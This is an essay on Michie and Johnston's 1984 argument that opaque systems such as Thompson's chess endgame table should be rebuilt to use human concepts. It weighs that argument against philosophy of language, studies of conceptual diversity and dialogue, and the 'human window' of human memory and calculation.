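# Shared mental structure between people and machines, and whether to redesign the machine or the user

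## The argument for redesigning the machine

People who work with a computer sometimes need to know why it produced a particular answer. A doctor may doubt a diagnosis, or an air traffic controller may see flights change course for no visible reason. Designers can meet that need by improving the system's interface, adding a component that explains its answers, rebuilding the system to work with ideas its users already have, or teaching users to think in the system's terms. In their 1984 book *The Creative Computer*, Donald Michie, emeritus professor of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, and Rory Johnston argued for rebuilding the system. They made the case in the chapter *Human Window on the World*, with a chess program as their main example.

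### Thompson's table

Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented the program at a 1977 meeting of the International Federation for Information Processing in Toronto. It played only one ending, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters expect to do so against any opponent.

According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, Thompson had taken up the problem to settle a dispute with the international master David Levy over whether anyone could generate a complete database for an ending. Chessprogramming wiki's *Thompson's Databases* traces his interest to a discussion and some bets of Levy's in 1974. Nobody had a complete set of rules for playing queen against rook, so Thompson had the machine work out in advance what to do in every possible position.

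The method works backwards from the positions in which the rook's side is in checkmate. The machine marks a position as a win in one if the queen's side can reach checkmate from it in a single move. A position with the rook's side to move is lost if every legal move leads to a position already marked as a win for the queen. The machine repeats these two steps, moving further from the end of the game each time, until it finds no new positions to mark. Every winning position then has a known distance from mate. For the queen's side, the best move shortens this distance fastest; for the rook's side, it keeps the distance as long as possible. Thompson loaded the moves into a table that pairs each arrangement of the pieces with the move to make. To play, the program looks up the position on the board and makes the listed move.

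Michie and Johnston put the number of positions at four million, but other counts are about half that. In *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy started from the 64⁴ ways to place four pieces on 64 squares (about 16.8 million), divided by roughly eight for the board's symmetry, and estimated two million entries. The chess software company ChessBase gives 1,900,000. The indexing scheme described on the Chessprogramming wiki explains this figure, since symmetry leaves 462 ways to place the two kings, and 462 × 64 × 64 is 1,892,352. Counting each arrangement twice, once for each side to move, gives 3.8 million, which is probably where the four million comes from.

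In Toronto the program played the rook's side. Thompson invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to try to beat it at the conference. They failed after many attempts, although every position they faced was a win for them. They found the program's defence bizarre. Players learn never to separate king and rook in this ending, since the rook seems to need the king's protection against the queen. The program repeatedly separated them, because in those positions some narrow line of play delayed the loss for longer.

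This account comes from Michie and Johnston, who were using it to argue a case. Some of the background details fit, since Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1977* lists Thompson's chess machine Belle fourth out of 16 at the computer championship in Toronto that August. Better support comes from two games that the grandmaster Walter Browne played against the same kind of table in 1978, which also show that ChessBase is wrong to date the table to the early 1980s. With perfect play, the queen's side never needs more than 31 moves to win the rook or give mate, and the rules allowed Browne 50. According to *Mark Rubery Chess*, Browne failed to win within that limit, then prepared for a rematch and captured the rook on move 50. The games show that the difficulty was real, though a grandmaster could narrowly overcome it with study.

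### Why the table held no reasons

Berliner and Day wanted to ask the program to explain its strategy, but the answer was always "It's in the table," and neither the program nor Thompson could explain further.

The users of Thompson's program could have read any entry they liked, and he could have told them exactly how it came to be there. But they still could not tell why the program did what it did, which made it an opaque system in the sense that matters for Michie and Johnston.

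A representation is the form in which a system holds what it knows, such as a table, a set of rules or a pattern of numbers. A concept is a category or relation that a thinker uses to group cases and draw conclusions about them. Michie and Johnston give an example of the kind of answer the masters would have accepted: at this stage White must drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. "Driving the king to the edge" is a concept. It covers a great many positions that look quite different and gives a player the same aim in all of them. Thompson's representation had no place for this concept, because each position had its own entry and the entries were not connected.

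In *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX explains the last 16 moves of Browne's second game with one idea, repeated zugzwang, which means leaving the opponent in a position where having to move does harm. He recommends that readers remember the tactic. A reader can apply that idea in another game, unlike 16 entries copied from the table.

Michie and Johnston contrasted the table with the expert system, a kind of program then about ten years old that holds a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and uses it to give advice. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, made explanation part of the definition. He wrote that a program that decides well but cannot account for its decisions in terms the human expert can relate to may be very valuable, but belongs in some other category. Each rule in an expert system has a situation part and an action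 part. The program finds the rules whose situation matches the current state of the problem, selects one and carries out its action, which may change the state, then repeats the process. When a user questions the advice, the program displays the sequence of rules that led to it. Michie called this a somewhat trivial but quite effective way to explain. It works because the displayed rules are the ones that produced the advice, and because a specialist supplied them, or at least approved them, in the vocabulary of the field.

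Michie and Johnston expected people to build lookup tables for much more than chess. Many problems are hard in one direction and easy in the other. Square roots are more tedious to calculate than squares, so a schoolchild could square every number likely to come up, write down the results in order, and then find roots by looking them up. Thompson had done the same thing with chess, and computer memory was getting cheaper fast. Michie and Johnston imagined a chemist asking why a pattern from a mass spectrometer indicates a certain compound, and learning only that the trillion-bit dictionary lists it that way. They found the same complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates objects that a reader who questions written words only gets the same answer over and over. The comparison is a little unfair to writing, because a book, though it cannot answer questions either, is written in human concepts,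 which a table of best moves lacks.

### The premises

From these cases Michie and Johnston drew a general argument. They put it in a few sentences, which come apart into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Beings of any kind, human or machine, can talk to each other only if "they share the same mental structures".
2. Nobody can change people's mental structures.
3. A new front end leaves the machine's structures as they were. (The front end is the part of a system that a user sees and handles, and designers can change it without changing the computation behind it.)
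4. So designers must rebuild the way the program solves problems, and changing how it deals with the user is not enough.

The premise that people and machines share "the same mental structures" is stronger than anything the authors use in their argument. The phrase suggests a machine with something like a human mind, and elsewhere in the chapter they do say that we must build computers in the image of the human mind. In practice, they require only that a person be able to recognize the program's representation as a familiar concept. Their example of a start in the right direction is the rule-based expert system, whose matching of rules is clearly not human thought. Requiring recognizable concepts is much easier to defend than requiring identical structures, and it is enough to support their conclusion about Thompson's table.

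Michie and Johnston assert that people cannot change but do not argue for it, and their chapter contains a counterexample. After describing the frustrated chemist, they add that he and his colleagues may be goaded into building new theories to explain what they find in the table, and that this would be a good thing. Chemists who did this would have learned new concepts from an opaque system. Browne's rematch also suggests that people can change. The premise is more plausible if it covers only the limits of human memory and calculation, which study cannot remove, and leaves open which concepts a person can learn within those limits.

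They support the premise about front ends with two comparisons. Orthopaedic shoes may help a patient with a rolling gait, but if the trouble lies in the hip joint, the patient also needs surgery. Giving a friendly front end to a program that deals with a very complex subject is like handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the earth blocks the view at any magnification. Both comparisons assume that the fault lies deep in the structure, but whether it does is the question in any given case. The assumption holds for Thompson's table, because a better display could show the moves more clearly but could not show goals that the table does not contain.

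The step to the conclusion is weaker, because it allows only two remedies, a new front end or a new computation. At least one other is possible: an explanation layer, a separate component that gives reasons for the output of a computation it did not perform. A year later, Michie himself proposed something that could serve as one. He wanted to use a learning program to compress giant lookup tables, of the kind Thompson had built, into rules that describe and explain their contents. If those rules replace the table, the designers have rebuilt the machine as the argument requires. But they could also let the table choose the moves and use the rules only to comment on them. The premises do not rule out this second arrangement. Ruling it out would require showing that reasons from outside the computation are unreliable, or that they do not help the user when they matter.

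Michie and Johnston describe an opposing view, which they call technomorphic, that a machine's way of playing chess or forecasting the weather is bound to differ from ours and ought to. On this view, brains and computers have such different strengths that a strategy suited to one will not suit the other, and a programmer who copies the limitations of a chess champion or a meteorologist defeats the purpose of using a machine. Michie and Johnston accept nearly all of this, but they reply that efficiency is not the only thing that matters when people have to work with a program, and they accept some loss of performance as a result.

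Ten years later, Vlaanderen (1994) came to a milder conclusion in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*. She wrote about the difficulty of getting an expert's knowledge into a machine whose formal representation does not fit it. The engineer, she concluded, must change the machine's representation "or at least adjust" it. But she rejected the idea that the machine should imitate the mind. Nobody calls a hammer an artificial fist, she argued, and a tool can do as well as a person or better on entirely different principles. She also thought the mismatch was less of an obstacle for people who only use a system's output than for those who build it. If she is right, people and machines can often work together usefully without the shared structures that Michie and Johnston thought necessary.

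### Where a black box will do

Michie and Johnston's demand does not cover every program. They say opacity is no real problem for tasks of low to moderate complexity, and that people have long lived with it without ill effects. A project director whose program schedules jobs better than he can has little reason to examine how it works as long as it does what he wants.

A task falls outside this class if it is so complex that people and machine have to solve it as partners, since each must then be able to follow the other's contribution. It also falls outside if it carries heavy responsibility, because lives or the running of an economy depend on it. The intended examples are air traffic control, air defence and nuclear power, where control-room accidents had already shown the harm confusion can do. The paper gives no threshold for either condition, so it offers little help to a designer whose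 case falls in between.

Michie and Johnston's best reason for the limit is a thought experiment. Two supervisors watch over an automatic system in a factory or a defence network, with orders to step in if it malfunctions. The system then does the equivalent of separating its king and rook. The supervisors cannot tell whether this is a fault or a good move that no person would have thought of, and the system can only repeat its answer. In Toronto the strange moves were correct, and a supervisor who overruled them would have hastened the defeat, but an error in the table might have produced moves that looked just as strange. Past performance does not settle the question, since the supervisors are there for the rare occasion when the system departs from it. Michie and Johnston therefore ask that people be able to refute a system's decisions as well as examine them. An officer warned that twenty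 missiles are on their way, for example, must be able to ask what the system based the warning on.

They also report that a good program can go unused if it cannot explain its answers. Doctors kept using one such program, which diagnosed acute abdominal pain, only under pressure from higher authority, despite its potential to save lives. Mycin, an expert system for infectious diseases, could tell a doctor how it had reached its advice. The chapter gives no figures for either program, and the doctors may have had other reasons for disliking the first, so the case illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it.

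### From tables to language models

Most of the systems that now raise this question are neural networks rather than tables or sets of rules. A neural network is a program made of a very large number of simple numerical operations, whose settings come from training on examples instead of from a programmer. The numbers it computes while processing an input are called its activations. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and today's AI assistants are built on such models. Many of them write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An engineer with access to the network can print every activation, just as Berliner and Day could have read every entry in the table, but the raw numbers are no more an explanation than the entries were.

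When a user asks a language model "why?", it answers in fluent prose, but the concepts in its answer may not be the ones it used to reach its output. The 1984 argument therefore still applies. The problem is also easier to overlook now than it was for Berliner and Day, who knew they had no explanation, because a user who reads a plausible explanation may not think to ask whether it is true.

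## What it means to share a mental structure

Michie and Johnston held that people and machines can talk only if they share the same mental structures, but they never said how much two parties must have in common to count as sharing one. A shared structure is a match between the concepts of two thinkers, and the dispute is over how close the match must be. Suppose two chess players are discussing the advice that White must drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. They could share any of five things:

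1. The same words. Both say "king", "drive" and "edge".
2. Agreement on what the words apply to. Both count the same squares as the edge of the board.
3. The same organisation of concepts. Both connect the edge with a lack of escape squares, and so with checkmate, and both think of a king in the corner as a similar case.
4. Memory and calculation on the same scale. Both can keep the plan in mind and look about equally far ahead.
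5. The same steps of reasoning. Both came to the plan by the same route.

Michie and Johnston asked for several of these without separating them. They wanted a person to recognize the program's representation as a familiar concept, which meant agreement on what words apply to and probably some similarity in how the concepts fit together. They also wanted the program's reasoning power and the way it held information to be "on a human scale". At the start of their next chapter they went further and wrote that the machines we build must "think the way humans think", which sounds like a demand for the same steps of reasoning.

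That last demand is too strong, and the same chapter contains the evidence against it. A few people make a living on stage by doing enormous sums in their heads. According to Michie and Johnston, their skill is in quickly planning a method that makes the arithmetic easy, not in being especially good at calculating. Most of the audience would do the same sum on paper by a different method, but they can still discuss it with the performer and check his answer.

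People don't need to share the same words either, since speakers of different languages can talk through interpreters. Similar memory and calculating ability matter mainly because these abilities limit how long an explanation a person can follow. It is harder to judge whether people need to agree on what words apply to and organise their concepts in the same way.

### The talking lion

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. He gave no argument for this, but shortly before it he described a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions, who may master the language and still not understand the people. The lion is probably a more extreme case. Even if it used words correctly, perhaps saying "gazelle" only when a gazelle was near, it lives so differently from us that we could not tell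 why it said what it said.

Berliner and Day had a similar problem with Thompson's chess program. They knew the rules and could understand each move on its own, like each of the lion's sentences. But they could not find an aim that connected one move to the next, so they could not make sense of the play as a whole.

The lion example therefore only weakly supports the premise as Michie and Johnston worded it. A hunter could communicate with a lion that reliably reported gazelles, and find its reports useful, without knowing what lions care about. But a person who wants reasons needs more than agreement on what the words apply to. The reasons have to connect with aims and consequences that the person already understands or can learn.

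### Davidson's argument about translation

One might doubt that the lion is possible, because if we could understand nothing it said, we would have no reason to think it was talking. The American philosopher Donald Davidson built an argument on this doubt in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued that nobody can make good sense of conceptual relativism, the view that people from different cultures or periods may organise the world with categories so different that no translation between them is possible.

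Davidson begins by tying concepts to language. If two people can translate each other's languages, they have the same conceptual scheme, or system of categories, however different their words. A speaker with wholly alien concepts would therefore need a language of which we could translate no significant part. Davidson thinks that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity is not speech, but he wants an argument for this. A speaker who asserts something, he says, must have quite specific beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly attribute such beliefs to anyone whose words we cannot translate. He admits that this shows a close connection between translating people's words and attributing beliefs to them, but does not prove his claim.

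A defender of alien concepts now needs a test, independent of translation, for whether something is a language. The usual proposals are that a language organises or fits either the world or our experience of it. Organising requires separate things to arrange. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and leave the shoes and shirts alone. If an alien language organises the world, it must sort the things in it, and once we can say which things, we have something in common with its speakers and can begin to translate.

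To fit all possible experience, past and future, is just to be true. An alien scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable". Davidson replies that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, separately from translation. He relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a satisfactory theory of truth for a language to yield a statement of this form for every sentence in it:

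*s* is true if and only if *p*.

Here *s* stands for a description of the sentence, and *p* for a translation of it into the language we are using. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. We would have nothing to put in place of *p* if the language were untranslatable.

The milder possibility is that only part of a language translates. Davidson imagines a ketch sailing past and your companion saying, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in the position of a small mast. He may have mistaken one for the other, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" differently from you. You can work this out only because you assume that he sees a boat and has mostly true beliefs about it. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts as true has to make the same assumption about nearly everything.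 Davidson calls this charity and thinks interpreters have to practice it. Disagreement makes sense only against a background of agreement, and when two people still disagree, no general principle settles whether they differ in their concepts or in their beliefs.

Undeciphered scripts are a problem for this argument. Nobody can read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but scholars are confident that it is writing. Davidson could answer that their confidence includes an expectation that they could translate it if they found enough text. That is a fair answer for the ancient Cretans, because we know they were people who traded and kept stores. It is less convincing for a machine, because we may have no such independent reason to expect a translation.

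If the argument works, it counts against the claim that a talking machine has entirely alien concepts. Anyone who treats the machine's output as a set of claims, some right and some wrong, has already interpreted most of it. The machine could still use a few words oddly, and people could discover that as they do with "yawl".

But Davidson's argument applies only to what we count as speech. Thompson's table and the activations inside a neural network make no assertions, so the argument doesn't show that we can interpret them. Applying charity to a language model may even mislead us, because we would assume that the model agrees with us when perhaps only its sentences, and not the computation behind them, use our concepts.

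Davidson also undermines the word "same" in Michie and Johnston's premise. He warned against concluding that all speakers share one conceptual scheme. If we cannot intelligibly say that schemes are different, he argued, we cannot intelligibly say that they are one either. An interpreter needs only a large amount of agreement, which is a matter of degree.

### How much people's concepts differ

Psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to measure how far people agree in their concepts of ordinary things (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*). In their first experiment, 1,799 people in the United States answered questions about either ten animals or ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. The other nine animals or politicians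 make 36 pairs, and each person saw every pair twice. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. When a pair came up again, people repeated their answer 88 percent of the time on average, so most were not choosing at random.

The researchers then grouped the people who had judged each word so that members of a group gave similar answers. They did not fix the number of groups in advance. Their statistical model assigns people to groups one at a time. Before it accounts for the answers, the *n*th person has a 1 in *n* chance of starting a new group and otherwise joins an existing one, with larger groups more likely to gain the new member. This favours a small number of groups, but the answers can raise the number once the model allows for how often people contradict themselves. A version without the bias towards fewer groups gave similar ranges.

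To estimate how many variants exist beyond the sample, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many groups in a sample have only one member, there are probably more groups left to find. The basic method adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number found, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If a sample had eight groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be 8 + 16/4 = 12. The researchers used a refined version of this formula.

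Their headline figure is at least ten to thirty variants of meaning for even common nouns, but the detailed results range more widely. The samples contained 5 to 13 variants for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician, and the estimates for the whole population ran from about 5 to 50. The chance that two people chosen at random shared a variant was about 14 to 70 percent for the animals and 13 to 33 percent for the politicians.

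People were mostly unaware of this. They tended to guess that around two thirds of people would agree with an answer, whether almost nobody did or about 80 percent did. Their guesses rose only when agreement was nearly universal. Most people whose answer almost nobody else shared still believed they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or a politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The number of variants was similar, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

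These counts depend on the method. Two people who know the same things about penguins may still answer differently, because one compares a penguin with a finch as birds and the other compares them by size. Repeating the questions in one session does not rule this out, because people may stick to the comparison they started with. Marti and colleagues also acknowledge that people who disagree about whether a seal is graceful may differ over what "graceful" means rather than over what seals are like. They suspect they underestimated the diversity, because they asked about few items and their participants were fairly similar.

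Even so, the study is good evidence that people do not need to organise concepts in the same way to talk. Two people can discuss the finch at a bird table even if one thinks of it as more like a chicken and the other as more like an eagle. Their conversation depends much more on whether they would pick out the same birds as finches, which the study did not test. The study also did not observe conversations, so people may understand each other less well than they suppose. Marti and colleagues suggest this as one reason why people talk past each other in political debates. But the premise is about whether people can talk at all, and if its strong reading were true, most people could not talk to most others.

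### Whether talk depends on alignment

The best evidence for a weaker version of the premise comes from research on conversation. The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod hold that a conversation succeeds when the speakers come to think of the situation in the same way. In their theory, each speaker has a situation model, a mental representation of who and what is under discussion, where things are and what causes what. In *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* (2004), they use "alignment" to mean that two speakers have the same representation.

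Much of their evidence comes from a game that Garrod and Anthony Anderson reported in 1987. Two players in separate rooms looked at the same maze on their screens, and each had to tell the other where they were. Some pairs described the maze as a set of shapes and spoke of an upside-down T or an L on its side. Others treated it as a network of paths and counted boxes along and up. Pairs often developed peculiar schemes, but both members used the same one. They even coordinated their use of single words. Once a pair used "row" for levels in a numbered series, as in "the fourth row", they used a different word for a level outside the series, as in "the bottom line".

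Players rarely negotiated any of this. Pickering and Garrod explain the alignment by priming. Hearing an expression makes a person more likely to use it and to adopt the way of thinking that goes with it. Priming also affects grammar. In one experiment, an actor with a script described a picture of a cowboy as either giving a robber a banana or giving a banana to a robber. The other person tended to copy the construction when describing the next picture. Alignment also occurs in hostile conversations, because people who argue or lie to each other still have to understand each other (Garrod and Pickering, 2004). Two people who disagree about the merits of two political parties must at least agree on which parties they mean.

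This supports Michie and Johnston in one way, because speakers do seem to work towards a common representation. But the premise treats shared structures as something two parties must have before they can talk. The players brought a language and some general ideas about space to the maze game, then built their shared description of the maze by talking.

Pickering and Garrod also say that matching situation models are not necessary in principle, and that successful dialogue needs only approximate alignment. A player who thought in shapes could keep a second model of a partner who thought in paths, and translate between the two. Pickering and Garrod consider this "wildly inefficient", because a person would have to maintain both models at once. That might be much less of a burden for a computer with plenty of memory, so a machine could keep the user's representation alongside its own, an arrangement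 Michie and Johnston did not consider.

Other researchers thought the theory claimed too much alignment or explained too little of what speakers do. Branigan, in *Full alignment of some but not all representations in dialogue*, argued that speakers can fully align their linguistic representations but only partly align their situation models, because each learns about the other's model indirectly, through language. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, in *Putting the interaction back into dialogue*, objected that the theory left out the interaction, and argued that any account of speaking and understanding has to start from the practices people use in conversation.

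Pickering and Garrod's example from the maze game gives some support to this objection. One player says that he is two along and one up. After some questions, his partner restates this as one along and one up, and he accepts it. About thirty turns later she repeats it, and this time he corrects her, saying that he is in the second box, so he is two along, and two up if the first box counts as one. They had apparently been counting differently without realizing it. They resolved the mismatch through her check and his objection, not through priming, which may have helped to hide it because both were using the same words.

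### Understanding through repair

On a rival account, people come to understand each other mainly through this kind of checking and correcting. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare conversation to a piano duet, in which the players have to choose the same piece and keep time with each other. Speakers likewise coordinate what they are talking about and how the talk proceeds. To do so, they draw on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they take each other to share, which Clark and Brennan say they have to update "moment by moment". Grounding is Clark and Brennan's name for the process of establishing that a remark has been understood.

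Two people share a small piece of mental structure when they agree on what a phrase refers to. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) models how they reach that agreement. The speaker offers a description such as "the tall one", and the listener may accept it simply by letting the conversation continue. If not, they repair, expand or replace the phrase until both accept it, with as little combined effort as they can. How much evidence of understanding they want depends on what is at stake. Brennan gives an example in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, where two men arrange to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be at the bar anyway, he needs less assurance that the other has understood the time.

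This account still requires shared structures. Clark and Brennan say that people cannot begin to coordinate without assuming a vast amount of shared information. But speakers can start with an imperfect match and improve the parts that turn out to matter. The finding that people overestimate agreement fits this account quite well, because assuming agreement saves effort and does little harm as long as the other person can object.

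Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, studied what happens when one party cannot object. In the early 1980s she filmed people using a large photocopier with a computerized help system that its designers meant to act as an expert adviser. She presented the work at a 1986 conference and published the talk with an afterword as *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021).

The help system began by asking what the user wanted to do. It used the answers to identify a goal and select a plan, which was a fixed sequence of steps. The screen then showed instructions for each stage. The last instruction on each screen called for an action the machine could detect, such as pressing a button or taking paper out of a tray, and that action brought up the next screen.

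Suchman had first-time users work in pairs so they would discuss what they were doing. She arranged her transcripts in four columns: what the users did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, what the machine did that the users could see, and the designers' reasons for it. Almost everything that helped her understand the users was in the first column. They read instructions aloud, asked each other what a phrase meant and explained what they thought the machine was doing. The machine registered only the few actions that changed its state, which Suchman compared to seeing the users through a pinhole.

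Misunderstandings went unnoticed because the designers had assumed that a user who pressed a certain button at a certain point was carrying out the corresponding step. A user who misread the instruction but pressed the button anyway sent the machine the same signal as one who had understood it. The machine moved on to the next screen, and the mistake might show up only later, when its cause was harder to find. Users could also conclude that something was wrong when nothing was. A colleague in the room would have noticed their confusion in either case, but the machine could not detect it.

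Suchman called her data preliminary, and the talk gives no count of how often such trouble occurred. The case is still a problem for Michie and Johnston, because the help system came much closer to their requirement than Thompson's table did. It held its knowledge as goals, plans and steps, which any user would recognize. Yet these familiar concepts did not prevent confusion when neither the user nor the system could detect that the other had applied them differently.

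She connected this with an older program, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA replied to typed remarks, and some people took it for a person. Weizenbaum observed that the program worked by hiding its lack of understanding, and that it would have to reveal its misunderstandings before anyone could build an effective communication system on it.

In her 2021 afterword, Suchman wrote that her argument still held and that there had been notably little progress towards machines capable of social interaction. Part of that judgement is now out of date. Users' talk, which the photocopier could not detect, is now the main input to an AI assistant, and a confused user can say so and get a different answer. But the assistant may not know what the user has done away from the screen, and a user who unknowingly misreads an answer will not mention it. The model's fluent replies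 may also hide its misunderstandings, as ELIZA's did.

### The version that survives

A much weaker version of the premise is true. Two parties can discuss a subject only if they agree closely enough for their purpose on what most of the relevant words apply to, and can find and correct the differences that matter. They can still organise their concepts differently and reason in different ways.

This is still a substantial requirement for a machine that has to give reasons. If it tells a chess player that the enemy king is short of escape squares, the player should be able to look at the board and count them. If the player does not follow, the machine has to do more than repeat its answer, perhaps by giving an example or a position in which the advice would change. It also needs a way to find out how the player understood the answer, and the photocopier shows that pressing the right button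 is poor evidence of that. People must be able to correct the machine too. Michie and Johnston wanted people to be able to refute a machine's decisions, which should mean that an objection can change what the machine does next. In *A Language Use Perspective on the Design of Human-Computer Interaction* (2002), Brock noted that software keeps only a limited record of what it and the user have done together, such as the history behind an undo command, and leaves the user to remember the rest.

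Thompson's table fails this test because it could only repeat its answer. But an explanation layer would let the player and the machine talk if it used "edge" and "escape square" as chess players do and could respond to their questions and objections. This would be true even if its reasons for a move had nothing to do with why the table contained that move.

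## The human window: how much memory and calculation a person can follow

A machine's explanation can be too long to follow even when the user knows every word in it. Michie's human window is the range of memory use and calculation within which a person can follow a program. In *Human Window on the World*, he and Johnston placed it on a scale from programs that rely mostly on calculation to programs that rely mostly on memory.

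A look-ahead program calculates a great deal and stores little, perhaps only the rules of the game. To choose a chess move, it tries every legal move, every reply to each of them, every answer to each reply, and so on, then works back from the last positions it reached to find the best first move. A look-up program such as Thompson's table stores every answer and only has to find the right entry. The human window is a narrow band between these extremes, where a program needs about as much memory and calculation as a person can manage.

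Programs at the two ends are hard to understand for opposite reasons. Someone who asks a look-up program why it made a move gets only the entry again. A look-ahead program can answer in full by printing every position it examined, but there may be a million or a hundred million of them, too many for anyone to absorb. Michie and Johnston compared this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where at least a hundred alarms went off within minutes. They thought that getting so much information at once caused the operators to make more mistakes.

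We can't tell from a program's playing strength whether people will be able to follow it. Thompson built strong programs at both ends of the scale. His table played its one ending perfectly. His program Belle, which played whole games, searched a tree of several million positions for each move and could beat 499 out of every 500 players, according to Michie and Johnston. A table full of bad moves would be weak, but no easier to understand than Thompson's.

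### What the figures for the brain imply

In their next chapter, Michie and Johnston estimated what a brain can do. It takes in about 30 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. It makes about 18 mental discriminations a second during intellectual work, and it can store about 10¹⁰ bits by the age of 50. They thought these figures might be wrong by about 50 percent. The storage figure fits the intake figure reasonably well. Taking in 30 bits a second for 50 years would give 4.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, but people sleep, forget and fail to pay attention.

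Suppose a person checks the look-ahead tree behind a single chess move, and each position takes only one discrimination. At 18 discriminations a second, a tree of one million positions would take about 15 hours without a break, and a tree of a hundred million would take 64 days. Michie and Johnston cite the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess masters, by contrast, rarely look more than six or seven half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and consider perhaps thirty positions in all.

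Suppose the person wants to learn Thompson's table instead. If each of its four million entries contains 10 bits, the table is 40 million bits. It would take about 15 days to read at 30 bits a second and would fill less than half a percent of the person's memory. Ten bits may be too few, since it takes 22 bits to identify one of four million positions and about five more to specify a move. At 27 bits an entry, the table would take six weeks to read and would fill about one percent of memory.

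On these figures, the table is small enough for a person to learn. But someone who had learned all of it would be like the program, able to play perfectly but unable to say why any move was good. The table is unintelligible because it has no concepts to connect one entry with another, not simply because of its size.

Michie and Johnston describe an engineer called Ed Seaman who had done something similar on a small scale. He could give the cube of any number up to 100 because he had memorized a phrase for each one, in which the consonants stood for digits. For 27 the phrase was "to buy each wife a home", which decodes to 19683. The answer is correct, but nothing in the phrase connects it to multiplying 27 by itself.

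The estimate of 15 days is also probably much too optimistic, because people do not store unconnected facts as fast as they take in a scene or a sentence. Grandmasters can recall a chess position after a brief glance, but not if the pieces are placed at random. The lack of connections between the table's entries makes it hard to understand, and would also make it hard to memorize.

Concepts also reduce calculation. Alexander Aitken, a professor of mathematics at Edinburgh, once multiplied 987,654,321 by 123,456,789 in his head in about half a minute. He saw that the first number times 81 is 80,000,000,001. He multiplied the second number by this product, which is easy because most of its digits are zeros, and divided the result by 81. Long multiplication would have required 81 single-digit products, and a table of the products of every pair of nine-digit numbers would need about 4 × 10¹⁷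 entries. Many people can follow Aitken's shortcut once it is explained, though few could have found it themselves.

This makes the human window harder to define than the scale suggests. Michie and Johnston defined it by amounts of memory and calculation, but also required that the program hold its information in a human way, which is not an amount. This second requirement matters most for Thompson's table. It also makes the window vary from person to person, because a concept that makes a problem manageable for one person may mean nothing to another.

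### Four programs for one ending

The computer scientists van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, looked at what lies between the two ends of the scale. They described four ways to program the ending that Thompson chose:

1. A table pairs every position with a move.
2. A search goes through the whole tree of moves and replies, using only the rules of chess.
3. A set of rules pairs classes of positions with moves. The programmer starts from the table, collects all the positions that call for the same move, and uses a learning program to find features they have in common. One rule that tests for those features can then replace many entries.
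4. A set of rules pairs classes of positions with smaller goals. A chess expert divides the ending into stages, each of which makes the rest of the win easier, and the program searches only far enough to reach the next goal.

Driving the enemy king to the edge of the board could be one of the goals in the fourth program. Such goals save a great deal of calculation because they divide one deep search into several shallow ones, and search trees grow exponentially with depth. If each player always had ten legal moves, a search 20 half-moves deep would end in 10²⁰ positions. Five searches of four half-moves each would end in 10,000 positions per search, or 50,000 in total.

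All four programs can win the ending, so any difference in how well people understand them does not reflect a difference in strength. But a player who goes from goal to goal may take longer to win than the table would, so the fourth program matches the first only if the task is to win in any number of moves.

Van Emden and Vellino also distinguished between understanding a program and being able to carry it out. If Thompson had printed the table like a telephone directory, anyone could use it, but they would not understand the moves. The full search is simple in principle, since it consists of the rules of chess and the assumption that what is good for one player is bad for the other, but nobody could carry it out by hand beyond a few moves. On this account, a program falls inside the human window if a person can both understand it and carry it out, as is the case for the third and fourth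 programs.

Michie and Johnston called both ends of the scale inscrutable, and van Emden and Vellino seem to disagree about the look-ahead end. Both views can be right because they concern different questions. A person can understand how a full search works in general and still be unable to find out why it chose a particular move, since the reason is spread over the whole tree. A supervisor deciding whether to overrule a system usually needs that reason.

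### Whether the intelligible program is also the cheapest

Michie and Johnston expected that making programs intelligible would mean losing some performance. Van Emden and Vellino argued that programs that use concepts can also need the fewest resources to run. We can plot every program that can play the ending by how much memory and calculation it needs. If we discard each program for which another needs less of one resource and no more of the other, the remaining programs form a curve.

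They argued that this curve bends towards the corner where memory and calculation are both low, at least on logarithmic scales. A search program can save time by storing earlier results, and the first bit of storage helps the most. Compressing a table saves space but adds some calculation to decode it, and again the first steps help the most. The computers available for a given sum form a second curve, since a buyer can trade a faster processor for more memory, and this one bends the other way. As the budget rises from zero, the two curves first touch somewhere in the middle. The cheapest way to play the ending is therefore closer to the programs that use rules and goals than to the full table or the full search.

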